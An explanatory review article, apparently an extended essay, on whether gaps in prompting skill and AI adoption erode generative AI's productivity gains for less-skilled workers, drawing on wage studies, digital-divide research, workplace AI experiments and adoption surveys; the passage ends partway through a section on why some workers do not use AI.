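# Do Gaps in Prompting Skill Erode AI's Productivity Gains for Less-Skilled Workers?

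## Two predictions about who gains from a new tool

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a request. Most people use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The text a user types in, called the prompt, can be a bare question or include instructions, background and pages of pasted documents. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists have run many experiments that give such a tool to some workers and not to others, and a good number of them found that weaker and newer workers gained most. Earlier research on computers and the internet had mostly found the opposite. It is still unclear whether differences in how well people use chatbots reduce the gains of less-skilled workers, or even leave them further behind than before.

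Suppose Ruth and Dan handle complaints for the same insurance company. Ruth has done the job for fifteen years and settles 60 cases a week, while Dan joined this spring and settles 40. The company now gives them both the same chatbot. Ruth may pull further ahead, because she knows what a good reply has to contain, asks for exactly that, and notices when the chatbot gets the policy wrong. Or Dan may catch up, because the chatbot supplies phrasing and procedural knowledge that Ruth already had.

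### Computers and the pay of educated workers

The case for Ruth rests on skill-biased technical change, in which technology raises the output of skilled workers more than that of unskilled workers, so employers want more skilled workers and pay them more. Economic theory doesn't require new technology to work this way. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, pointed out that a computer could complement skilled workers, which would widen pay gaps, or substitute for them, which would narrow the gaps.

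Computers appeared to widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers in the United States in the 1980s. College graduates earned 38 percent more than high school graduates in 1979 and 55 percent more in 1989. Over the second half of the decade, the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6 to 37.4 percent. By 1989, 58 percent of college graduates used one at work, compared with 29 percent of high school graduates and 8 percent of people who had not finished high school.

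Krueger used national survey data to ask whether computer users earned more than similar people who did not use computers. In 1989 the raw difference in hourly pay was 38 percent. It fell to about 21 percent after he controlled for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar factors, and to 11 percent when he compared people within the same detailed occupation and industry. Overall, he put the premium at 10 to 15 percent, and he estimated that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s.

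Each additional control in that series of estimates shrinks the premium, so traits that no survey records might shrink it further. Employers may simply have given computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Krueger argued that the number of users grew by half in five years, which must have brought in less exceptional workers, so the premium should have fallen if it reflected only selection. Instead, it rose slightly. His own breakdown by task is less reassuring, because the best-paid use of a computer was email, which he attributed to use by senior executives, who did not owe their positions to email.

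The lasting objection came from the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who showed in 1997 that German workers who used pencils on the job also earned more. Pencils are unlikely to have changed the wage structure, so a similar premium for computers is weak evidence that computers did. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) used a newer wave of the same German survey, covering more than 30,000 employees in 1998/99. The pencil premium had vanished, but computer users still earned about 15 percent more, even after controlling for the use of pencils, calculators and telephones. Spitz-Oener's explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers take over work that follows programmable rules and help people with analysis and with dealing with others. Computer users had moved strongly towards analytical and interpersonal tasks since 1979, and pencil users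 had not.

Timing also counts against computers as the main cause of rising American inequality. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, reports that most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, but by Krueger's own figures, fewer than one workplace in ten had a personal computer in 1984. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) covers 1940 to 1996 and finds strong and persistent growth in demand for college graduates, most of it from firms hiring more educated staff within the same narrow industries. That pattern fits a technological cause, but it began decades before the office PC.

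The wage studies show that workers with computers tended to earn more, but because employers chose who got a computer, we can't tell from these studies what Dan would gain from getting one. To measure that gain, researchers need a technology whose arrival employers did not control.

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, studied a public programme in Norway that paid for broadband access points. Because funding was limited, the network reached some places before others, so some firms could get broadband while comparable firms were still waiting. Comparing these firms separates the effect of broadband from the effect of being a firm that is keen to adopt it. Broadband improved the productivity and labour market outcomes of skilled workers and worsened both for unskilled workers.

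This result is harsher than skill bias requires, because unskilled workers lost rather than just gaining a little less than their skilled colleagues. It is the best evidence from before AI for the prediction that Ruth pulls ahead. However, it does not show that unskilled workers used the internet badly. A firm that gets broadband may reorganise its work around its skilled staff, and then even a clerk who uses the internet well can lose out.

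### The digital divide after everyone is online

Sociologists and communication researchers looked more closely at individual users. They first studied the digital divide as the gap between people with internet access and people without it. That gap explained less as access spread. In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai argued that researchers should instead look at what people can do once they are online, and she tested this by watching them.

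In 2001 she invited 54 randomly chosen internet users from a suburban county in New Jersey to a university office and asked each of them to find five things on the web: local cultural events, music to listen to, tax forms, art made by children, and a page comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion. She set no time limit and encouraged people to keep trying. Only 61 percent found the page on the candidates, and half completed all five tasks. Those who completed all five took between two and a half minutes and half an hour in total.

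Education was not consistently related to success in her sample. People with a graduate degree completed 4.4 tasks on average, people whose highest degree was a bachelor's completed 3.8, and people without any college degree completed 4.4. The last average is high partly because some of that group were current students. Without the students it drops to 4.1, but only eight people remain, and they were younger than the graduates. Age predicted skill much more clearly.

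Education mattered more clearly in larger tests in the Netherlands. Alexander van Deursen and Jan van Dijk of the University of Twente split internet skill into medium-related skills, such as opening files and not getting lost between pages, and content-related skills, such as choosing search terms, judging sources and using the results to reach a goal. In *Internet Skills Performance Tests* (2011), van Deursen gave health-related assignments to 88 people, with equal numbers from low, middle and high levels of education. They completed 73 percent of the tasks that required basic browser operation, 50 percent of those that required finding and evaluating information, and 35 percent of those that required acting on the information. Education was the most important predictor of success on the last two kinds.

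Practice did not close the gap. In *Rethinking Internet skills*, van Deursen, van Dijk and Peters (2011) combined three such tests and found that people with more years online had better medium-related skills, but neither years online nor weekly hours online made a difference to content-related skills. Older people struggled with the browser, but they handled content better than young people once the comparison accounted for that.

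A chatbot removes much of the medium-related difficulty, since anyone who can write a sentence can operate it. Users must still decide what to ask for and whether to believe the reply, and these skills resemble the ones that varied with education and did not grow with exposure. The analogy is limited because a search engine returns a list of pages that the user must read and combine, while a chatbot does this itself and can ask what the user meant.

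Researchers now speak of three levels of the digital divide, which the review *Determinants of Internet skills, use and outcomes* describes as access to the internet, skills and use, and the tangible benefits people get from being online. *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) concluded that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet in several important areas of life. They benefited more because they achieved more with the use they made of it, rather than because they used it more extensively.

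### The case that Dan catches up

David Autor, the MIT economist who helped document the growing demand for college graduates, has become the best-known advocate of the opposite prediction for AI. He argued in 2024 that older software, which followed explicit rules, took over routine office and factory work but left judgment to professionals, whose judgment became more valuable. AI learns from examples and can support judgment itself, so a nurse with a good AI system might make some decisions that now belong to doctors, and a paralegal might do some of a lawyer's work. Autor adds that workers need a foundation of training in the field, because the system guides a decision that a person still has to make.

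*Will AI Democratize Skills?* (Lombardi, 2026) makes a related case and describes an experiment. Lombardi and her co-authors asked people with either a high school diploma or a postsecondary degree to answer an email from a boss, which required working through several sources of information. A random half had an AI assistant built into the page. Without it, the less-educated participants did significantly worse. With it, both groups improved, but the less-educated improved much more, which closed three quarters of the gap. Lombardi interprets this as the tool making it easier to write and assemble an answer, which holds back people with less schooling more than graduates.

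Her team also found that better-educated participants more often wrote structured prompts, with specific instructions that guided the assistant through the problem. The tool narrowed the gap even though the people it helped least were the more skilful prompters. This comparison can't establish whether better prompts explain the remaining quarter of the gap, because graduates also added their own text to what the assistant wrote.

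### Three ways to be less skilled

Dan is new to the job. Suppose he also left school at eighteen and settles fewer cases than his colleagues. These three traits can occur separately, and researchers use different ones to identify less-skilled workers.

Lombardi's participants and the high school graduates in Krueger's data were less skilled in the sense of *less educated*. In the best-known study of AI at work, the customer-support agents who gained most were *less experienced*, meaning newer to the job. Other researchers sort people by how well they did before AI arrived, and call those at the bottom *lower performing*.

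A new recruit may have a master's degree, and a clerk with twenty years' service may be slow. If AI mainly passes on the know-how of a trade, it should help the recruit more than the clerk. If the benefit depends on writing a clear brief and reading the answer critically, schooling may matter more than time in the job. A finding about inexperienced workers therefore does not apply to less educated or lower-performing workers without further evidence. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), a running review of the research, groups less experienced and lower-performing workers together when it describes who gains in controlled studies.

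Sorting workers by past performance can mislead, because anyone who scores badly on one test was probably a little unlucky that day and will tend to do better the next time, with or without AI. A sound study therefore compares low scorers who got the tool with low scorers who did not.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Each worker's output with AI is their output without it, plus the number of times they use the tool multiplied by what they gain on an average use. Subtracting Dan's line from Ruth's gives the gap between them:

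*Gap with AI = gap without AI + (use by the skilled × their gain per use) − (use by the less skilled × their gain per use)*

The gain per use can be negative, because a worker who accepts a wrong answer may end up worse off than with no answer.

The *remaining gap* is the gap with AI divided by the gap without it. A value below 1 means AI narrowed the gap, which economists call a leveling effect, and a value above 1 means AI widened it. In Lombardi's experiment the remaining gap was 0.25.

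*Erosion* means that less-skilled workers gain less from AI than they would if they used it as well as skilled workers do. *Reversal* means that skilled workers gain more than the less skilled, so the gap widens. Some invented numbers for Ruth and Dan show how one can occur without the other. Before AI, the gap between them was 20 cases a week.

| Situation | Ruth's gain | Dan's gain | Gap with AI | Remaining gap |
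|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dan uses the tool as often and as well as Ruth | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 8 | 0.40 |
| B. Dan uses it as often, but asks and checks less well | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 | 12 | 0.60 |
| C. As in B, and Dan uses it half as often | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 18 | 0.90 |
| D. As in B, and Dan uses it a quarter as often | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 21 | 1.05 |
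| E. Both use it equally often and well, but it suits Ruth's cases better | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 24 | 1.20 |

In situation A, Dan gains four times as much per use as Ruth because the chatbot tells him things she already knew. Situation A is the benchmark for measuring erosion. In B, he asks less well and handles four fewer cases a week than in A. The gap still shrinks from 20 to 12, and he still gains three times as much as Ruth. Weaker prompting has eroded his larger gain without reversing it, but anyone who looked only at the narrowing gap would miss the erosion.

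In C the leveling has almost disappeared, and in D it becomes a reversal. Most of the loss in both cases comes from Dan using the tool less, rather than from his weaker prompts. Situation E is a reversal without erosion. Dan uses the chatbot as well as possible, but the technology favours the kind of work Ruth does. Norwegian broadband may have been a similar case, and lessons in prompting would not help in such cases.

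When the gap stays close to its old size, whether it has widened or narrowed can depend on the units. In D, Ruth's extra 4 cases are a 6.7 percent increase on her 60, and Dan's extra 3 are a 7.5 percent increase on his 40, so the gap widens in cases but narrows slightly in proportion. Many experiments report percentages, and a larger percentage gain for weaker workers does not prove that the absolute gap has shrunk.

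Erosion is also harder to measure than reversal. Researchers can measure a reversal by comparing both groups' output with and without AI. To measure erosion, they have to estimate how well Dan would have done if he had used the tool as Ruth does, which requires changing how he works with it, for example by training him or giving him better prompts.

Four steps have to go right for a chatbot to improve Dan's work. He has to use it, he has to ask it for something, the model has to give an answer that is good enough for the job, and he has to judge that answer and decide what to keep. The first step determines the "use" in the formula, and the other three together determine the gain per use. Failure at a late step can cancel success at the earlier ones. For example, an excellent prompt doesn't help Dan if he sends the customer a reply that quotes the wrong policy.

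Many experiments hold some of these steps fixed. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* calls everything between access and realised value the "adoption margin", including whether people take up the tool, which tasks they bring to it and how they interact with it. Controlled studies reduce differences in much of that margin when they tell everyone to use the tool, set the task and show people how it works. In the formula, use is then about the same for both groups, and only the gain per use can differ. Some workplace tools also remove the need to write a prompt, as when software reads a customer's chat and suggests a reply before the agent has typed anything.

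## Why AI assistance often helps weaker workers most

The argument that Dan catches up depends on the chatbot giving him phrasing and procedural knowledge that Ruth already has. The same reasoning applies to a new programmer who receives working code or a weak writer who receives a clear structure. Dan can benefit this way without any talent for using AI, as long as the tool supplies what he lacks without much help from him. The experiments that found this leveling effect used tools that varied considerably in how much help they needed from users.

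### A model of tasks that become easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, express this mechanism in a formula. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and a worker's output on one task as the product of three things:

*output = time × productivity × match*, or *y = ℓ · γ · f(h, r)*

Here ℓ is the share of working time the worker spends on the task, and γ is how productive people are at the task regardless of skill. The match f depends on the worker's skills, h, and the skills the task requires, r. Technology *augments* workers when it raises γ and *automates* the task when it does the work in their place. Althoff and Reichardt add a third possibility, which they call *simplification*, in which technology lowers the skill requirement r.

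A made-up version of f shows why this matters for Ruth and Dan. In it, anyone whose skill meets the requirement has a match of 1, and anyone below it has a match equal to their skill divided by the requirement. Handling complaints requires a skill of 8, which Ruth has. Dan has 4, so his match is 0.5 and he produces half as much per hour as Ruth. A tool that raises γ by 20 percent makes both 20 percent more productive, so Dan still produces half as much as Ruth. A tool that lowers the requirement from 8 to 5 does nothing for Ruth but raises Dan's match to 0.8. The difference between their matches shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the remaining gap is 0.4 of the original.

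Althoff and Reichardt estimated a richer version of f from a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1979. They then used large language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of wages near the top of the distribution to wages near the bottom falls by 24 percent, almost entirely because of simplification. When they account for lower-skilled workers' slower adoption of AI, the ratio falls by 15 percent.

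These figures do not add independent evidence for leveling. Althoff and Reichardt included simplification because experiments had already found that AI helped lower-skilled workers most, and they used their model to estimate what would happen to wages if that pattern held across the economy. The formula is still useful because it also allows for the opposite case, where technology makes a task more demanding. A chatbot might do both at once, reducing how much Dan needs to know about insurance rules but requiring him to be better at explaining a problem, a skill he may also lack.

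### Suggested replies for support agents

The best-known evidence comes from a tool that workers could use without explaining their task to it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company's customers were small businesses in the United States, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and the agent spent much of that time diagnosing the problem.

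The assistant ran on a GPT model from OpenAI. Its developers had trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether a top performer had handled them. During a chat, the software used the conversation to show the agent possible replies and links to technical documents. The agent could send, edit or ignore a suggestion and didn't have to write a prompt.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Agents on the same team received access at different times because each first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people ran these sessions, and the company had a limited budget for licences. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared the change in each agent's output after gaining access with the change over the same months among agents without it.

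Managers decided which agents got access first, and the agents they chose were already solving more problems per hour. The comparison removes such differences if they stay constant over time, but it would mislead if managers had picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers used the date when each agent's team first got access, which depends less on the individual, and found a larger effect. A randomised pilot with 22 treated agents gave similar results, although the researchers could not identify its original control group.

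Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed on average.

Gains varied widely between agents. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ranked agents by an index of speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction. Agents in the lowest fifth solved 0.5 more problems per hour, a rise of 36 percent, while those in the highest fifth solved no more than before. Similarly, agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six. The best agents solved a slightly smaller share of their problems and received slightly lower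 customer ratings. These figures come from the version of the paper published in 2025. Older articles cite the 2023 working paper, which put the average gain at 14 percent and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34 percent.

Other results also support the idea that the assistant supplied what agents lacked. It shortened chats by 15 percent on the kinds of problem an agent had met least often, and by 10 percent on the most familiar kinds. Weaker agents also changed their writing more than strong ones did. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This is a noticeable convergence, since a single agent's messages from different months score only 0.67, though changes in what customers asked about could also have contributed to it.

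Agents followed about 38 percent of the suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month still became about 10 percent more productive, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. Following suggestions may not have caused the larger gain, because agents chose how closely to follow them, and the suggestions may have suited some agents better. The strongest agents also followed a larger share of suggestions over time, although they had the least to gain from doing so. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suspect that some of them accepted adequate suggestions because that was quicker than writing better replies.

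When the software broke down, the researchers could test whether agents had learned anything from it. If agents had only been copying its suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed. One month after getting the assistant, agents were hardly faster during a breakdown than they had been before AI, but after three months they were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, which fits the idea that they learned by trying the replies and seeing how customers reacted. The estimates are noisy, however. Breakdowns were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and the researchers could measure only how long a chat took, not whether the agent solved the problem.

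People seem to learn less from an assistant when they use it for a shorter time. In an Argentine experiment by Lombardi and her co-authors, the education gap narrowed only modestly when participants went on to work without the assistant, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas's running review of the research. The participants had used the assistant for one task, whereas the support agents had used theirs for months.

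### How a study can exaggerate leveling

Among the support agents, the gap narrowed in both absolute and percentage terms. The weaker agents gained 0.5 problems per hour, or 36 percent, which implies they started at about 1.4, while the strongest agents gained nothing. The absolute gain matters because weaker workers start from a low base, so a large percentage gain can be a small gain in output.

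Some outcomes also have a maximum. If graders mark letters from 1 to 7 and Ruth already scores 7, a tool that improves her letters can't raise her score, and Dan appears to catch up. The support agents solved 82 percent of their problems before AI, so the best of them had little room to improve on that measure. Problems solved per hour has no such limit, and the top fifth didn't gain there either, so a ceiling doesn't explain that result. The task itself can also have a limit, as when a customer only needs to know whether the policy covers a cracked windscreen and Ruth already answers correctly.

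The third problem, harder to spot, comes from sorting workers by past performance. Scores that were partly due to luck drift back towards the average with or without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. This drift looks just like AI narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger workers.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen customer-service agents for four weeks in early 2024, while 3,045 others worked without it. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click. As at the software company, agents did not have to ask for anything.

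On average, access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9 percent and the length of the chat by 1.1 percent. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem. Alibaba chose at random who got the tool, so these estimates are sound.

Ni and colleagues then sorted agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows the change in ratings among agents who had the assistant, alongside the effect that the study attributes to the assistant.

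| Agents, by earlier rating | Rating before | Rating with the assistant | Change | Reported effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 |
| Second | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.264 | +0.185 |
| Middle | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.135 | +0.076 |
| Fourth | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.029 | −0.024 |
| Highest fifth | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 |

The two right-hand columns are close to each other, which is a warning sign. If the study had compared the lowest fifth with untreated agents who also started in the lowest fifth, any rebound among the untreated would have reduced the estimate. The regression Ni and colleagues report has terms for each agent, each day, and access within each fifth, but none for how the untreated agents in each fifth changed. It therefore seems to measure every fifth against the same general trend, so a rebound that would have happened anyway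 counts as an effect of AI.

That rebound could be large. The agents had received about 37 ratings each before the trial, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so chance alone typically moves an agent's average by about 0.3 points. Averages based on few ratings vary more, and agents with such averages tend to end up in the lowest or highest fifth. The 0.16-point fall among the best-rated agents may be entirely due to chance. The 0.8-point rise among the lowest-rated agents is probably too large to be chance alone, but chance likely explains some of it.

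This problem matters less for measures that did not determine the ranking. Chats became 5.7 percent shorter in the lowest fifth, while their length did not change significantly in the highest fifth, which is evidence that the gap in speed narrowed. Customers of the highest-rated agents also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that when these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other customers' chats and took longer to reply in the original one. They interpret this as a disruption of a routine that had worked well.

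The study of the software company is better protected against regression to the mean. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors averaged three performance measures over three months before ranking agents, which reduces the effect of luck. They also plotted output for each third of the skill ranking. If luck explained the pattern, the top third's output should have fallen after they got the assistant, but output rose in all three groups. Their results by months in the job avoid the problem altogether, because grouping agents by start date doesn't rely on a noisy performance score.

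### Suggested code for software developers

Support agents work through fairly standard problems, so leveling may not extend to work that needs long training. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies gave some developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which reads the code a developer is writing and suggests how to continue. Microsoft and Accenture chose the early group at random and withheld Copilot from the other developers for seven and four months, respectively. The manufacturer gave everyone access over two months, with some teams getting it up to six weeks before others.

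Developers who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for colleagues to review. Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, reports that recent hires and junior developers increased their output by 27 to 39 percent, and senior developers by 8 to 13 percent. These percentages do not show whether the absolute gap in output shrank. For both groups to gain equally in absolute terms, senior developers would need to have completed two to five times as many pull requests as juniors before using Copilot. That is a large difference, so the gap more likely shrank.

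It is less clear that each use of Copilot helped juniors more. Demirer told Walsh that newer and more junior developers adopted it at higher rates, so some of their advantage comes from using it more. In the formula for the gap, higher adoption counts toward the number of uses rather than the gain per use.

Pull request counts also don't measure code quality, and the researchers could not see the code itself. They could see how often developers compiled and tested it. The number of these builds rose by 38 percent, but the share that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Developers may have been accepting suggestions, running them to see if they worked, and trying again. If less experienced developers did this more often, counting pull requests would overstate how far they caught up.

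Other studies of coding tools differ on who gains more. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, junior staff gained more from an AI coding assistant, while senior staff had no significant gain. In an internal Google test of AI code suggestions and related features, developers spent 21 percent less time on each task, and the more experienced ones benefited more. aleximas suggests that experienced developers may benefit more because AI code needs a lot of checking and judgment. If so, a tool that needs little prompting can still favour skilled workers when they are better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

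### Handing in the chatbot's own text

Unlike these workers, the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had to put their requests into words. The researchers gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release, and gave half of them access to ChatGPT. That group finished in 40 percent less time, and its work scored 18 percent higher for quality. Differences between workers also narrowed, because people who had written poorly without ChatGPT improved most.

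The Decoder reported that most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. This weakens what looks like the best evidence that weaker workers can do well with a tool they have to prompt. If Ruth and Dan both hand in the chatbot's letter, they get the same mark because the same program wrote both letters. The gap in their marks disappears even if Dan writes no better than before and could not have told whether the letter was right.

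*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, calls this "passive pasting" and argues that such gains point towards automation of the task rather than learning by the worker. An employer who needs press releases still benefits, because the company gets better text in less time. But pasting can improve weaker workers' output only when the chatbot's text is better than what they would have written. A group of management consultants did worse with AI than without it on a task beyond the model's abilities.

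Pasting also works best when the request is easy to write. An experiment has to tell every participant what to produce, so participants can copy instructions that already contain much of what a good prompt needs. At work, Dan may have only a forwarded email and a vague idea of what his manager wants. He would have to spend time working out what to ask for, so gains outside the experiment may be smaller.

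More than 70 percent of the experiments reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used simple tasks. They classified tasks as simple or complex by how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is, and how much their parts depend on each other. Novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. Prompts are easiest to write when the goal is clear and the task needs little context, so the experiments that found AI narrowing the gap between workers may be the ones in which weak prompting would have done the least harm.

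### How much each tool left to the user

The table orders the four main studies by how much asking the tool required.

| Study | What the worker had to ask for | What the worker still had to judge | What it can show about prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Nothing; replies appeared during the chat | Which replies to send or edit | Almost nothing |
| Ni and colleagues | Nothing; a diagnosis and a solution appeared | Which messages to send or edit | Almost nothing |
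| Cui and colleagues | Very little; the tool continued the developer's own code | Whether the code worked | Little, because the code on screen served as the request |
| Noy and Zhang | A typed request, based on written instructions | Whether the text was good enough to hand in | Something, for short and well-specified tasks |

In the two customer-service studies, the software's developers had already decided that the model would receive the whole conversation and what kind of reply it should produce, so a new agent's request was as complete as a veteran's. The leveling in those studies shows that weaker agents lacked something that AI could supply. The studies resemble situation A in the table of Ruth and Dan's gains, where Dan uses the tool as well as Ruth does. They do not show how much of his gain would remain if he had to write his own prompts in an empty chat window to get the same reply.

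Copilot is a slightly harder case because experienced developers may have received better suggestions without writing prompts in the ordinary sense, simply by naming things clearly and writing comments about what the next part should do. Both give the tool more context. Cui and colleagues did not measure this effect, but if it occurred, it was not enough to stop juniors from gaining more in percentage terms.

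A direct test would give all agents the same model but show suggested replies to half of them and make the other half ask for them. If novices gained less when they had to ask, while experienced agents did equally well either way, the difference would show how much having to ask reduces novices' gains. None of the four studies made that comparison. Noy and Zhang's experiment comes closest to the version where people have to ask, and its weaker writers still caught up, so poor prompts cannot have erased their whole advantage on those tasks. But everyone in that experiment had been to college, so it provides little evidence about workers with less schooling.

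## Who uses the tool at all

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, which gave people ChatGPT and a ready-made task, weaker writers narrowed the gap with stronger ones. On the job, less-skilled workers may get neither, or they may have a chatbot and never use it.

Imas and Shukla, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, use this difference to explain why experiments and surveys seem to disagree. Outside experiments, people decide whether to use AI, and those who do tend to already have more education and higher pay. AI can therefore narrow the gap between people who use it and still widen the gap between the groups they come from.

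So far, the gap has widened much more clearly in use than in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of Danish workers to government records. Most employers in occupations where chatbots can help had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

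### Use by education, pay, age and sex

The Real-Time Population Survey asks roughly 5,000 American adults every quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. Among those with a job, 33.3 percent said yes in the third quarter of 2024 and 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

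Use differs most by education and pay. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in August 2024, about 40 percent of American workers with a bachelor's degree used generative AI at work, compared with 20 percent of those without one. The economists who run the American survey have since conducted a version of it in six European countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines answers from 34,499 workers in mid-2025 and 20,916 in early 2026. Across the seven countries, workers with a university degree were on average 25 percentage points more likely to use AI at work than those without one.

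The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found an even larger difference in November 2025. In its survey, which the bank describes as representative of the US population, 58.7 percent of college graduates and 22.9 percent of other workers had used AI in their current job in the previous twelve months. The share rose with pay, from 15.9 percent of workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3 percent of those earning over $200,000. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access to Training* (2026), a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports these figures but not the number of respondents. The surveys ask different questions, so the larger gap does not prove that the difference is growing, but none of them suggests that it has closed.

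The gap between men's and women's use of AI looks smaller in recent data. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found women 16 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work. The difference persisted among coworkers doing similar jobs in the same workplace. In the United States, the gap was 9 points in August 2024. In the seven-country survey it averaged 4 points, and in Germany women used AI slightly more than men.

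AI use rises with education but falls with age and experience. In the seven-country survey, workers up to 45 were 14 percentage points more likely to use AI than older ones. Among the Danish workers, the likelihood of having used ChatGPT was 0.6 points lower for each additional year of experience. If that pattern held at the insurance company, Ruth, with her fifteen years of experience, would be about 9 points less likely to use it than Dan.

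So whether Dan is likely to use the tool depends on why he counts as less skilled. He is more likely to use it than Ruth because he is a newcomer, which should help him catch up, but less likely because he left school at eighteen. The evidence on lower performers is more indirect. Danish workers who went on to use ChatGPT were already earning slightly more than non-users before it existed, even though they had less time in the job. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret this as a sign that higher achievers within each age group were more likely to take up the tool.

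### Occasional use and heavy use

Most of these surveys count both a worker who tried ChatGPT once and one who uses it all day as users. About half of the Danish workers had used ChatGPT at some point, but only about a third of those were still using it actively, Humlum says in a recording published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Only 7 percent paid for a subscription.

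The share of Americans who use AI regularly at work is also well below the 45 percent who use it for their job at all. A two-year study by Gallup and two nonprofits found that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) puts weekly use at three in ten. Groundwork is an advocacy group, but it ran the survey with the polling company Ipsos, and its estimate is close to Gallup's.

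Income differences in AI use seem larger for daily use than for any use at all. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites American census data in which 77 percent of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI for any purpose in the previous two months, against 42 percent in households earning under $25,000. It also cites a poll of American and British workers for the *Financial Times*, in which more than 60 percent of high earners used AI every day, compared with 16 percent of lower earners. The richer group was less than twice as likely to use AI at all, but almost four times as likely to use it daily. This comparison is only suggestive because the two polls define their groups differently.

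*Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many workers in each occupational group used generative AI and what share of their working hours those users spent with it.

| Occupation group | Workers who use generative AI | Share of users' work hours spent with it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal services | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| Office and administration | 26.7% | 17.8% |
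| Sales | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Business and finance | 42.4% | 10.8% |
| Management | 54.3% | 16.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 63.5% | 16.9% |

Workers in computing were more than three times as likely to use AI as workers in personal services, but users in the two groups spent fairly similar shares of their time with it. Users in office and administrative jobs spent the largest share of any group. Most clerks don't use AI, but clerks who use it do so about as heavily as programmers, so for clerks, at least, the main difference seems to be whether they use it at all.

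### Why some workers don't use it

Some jobs contain less work that a chatbot can do. The lowest rates of use are in jobs such as cleaning, caring for animals and serving fast food, and they would stay low even if everyone in those jobs wrote perfect prompts. Among American workers who told the New York Fed that AI training was unimportant to them, 48.5 percent said they didn't expect to use AI in their job, which was the most common reason.

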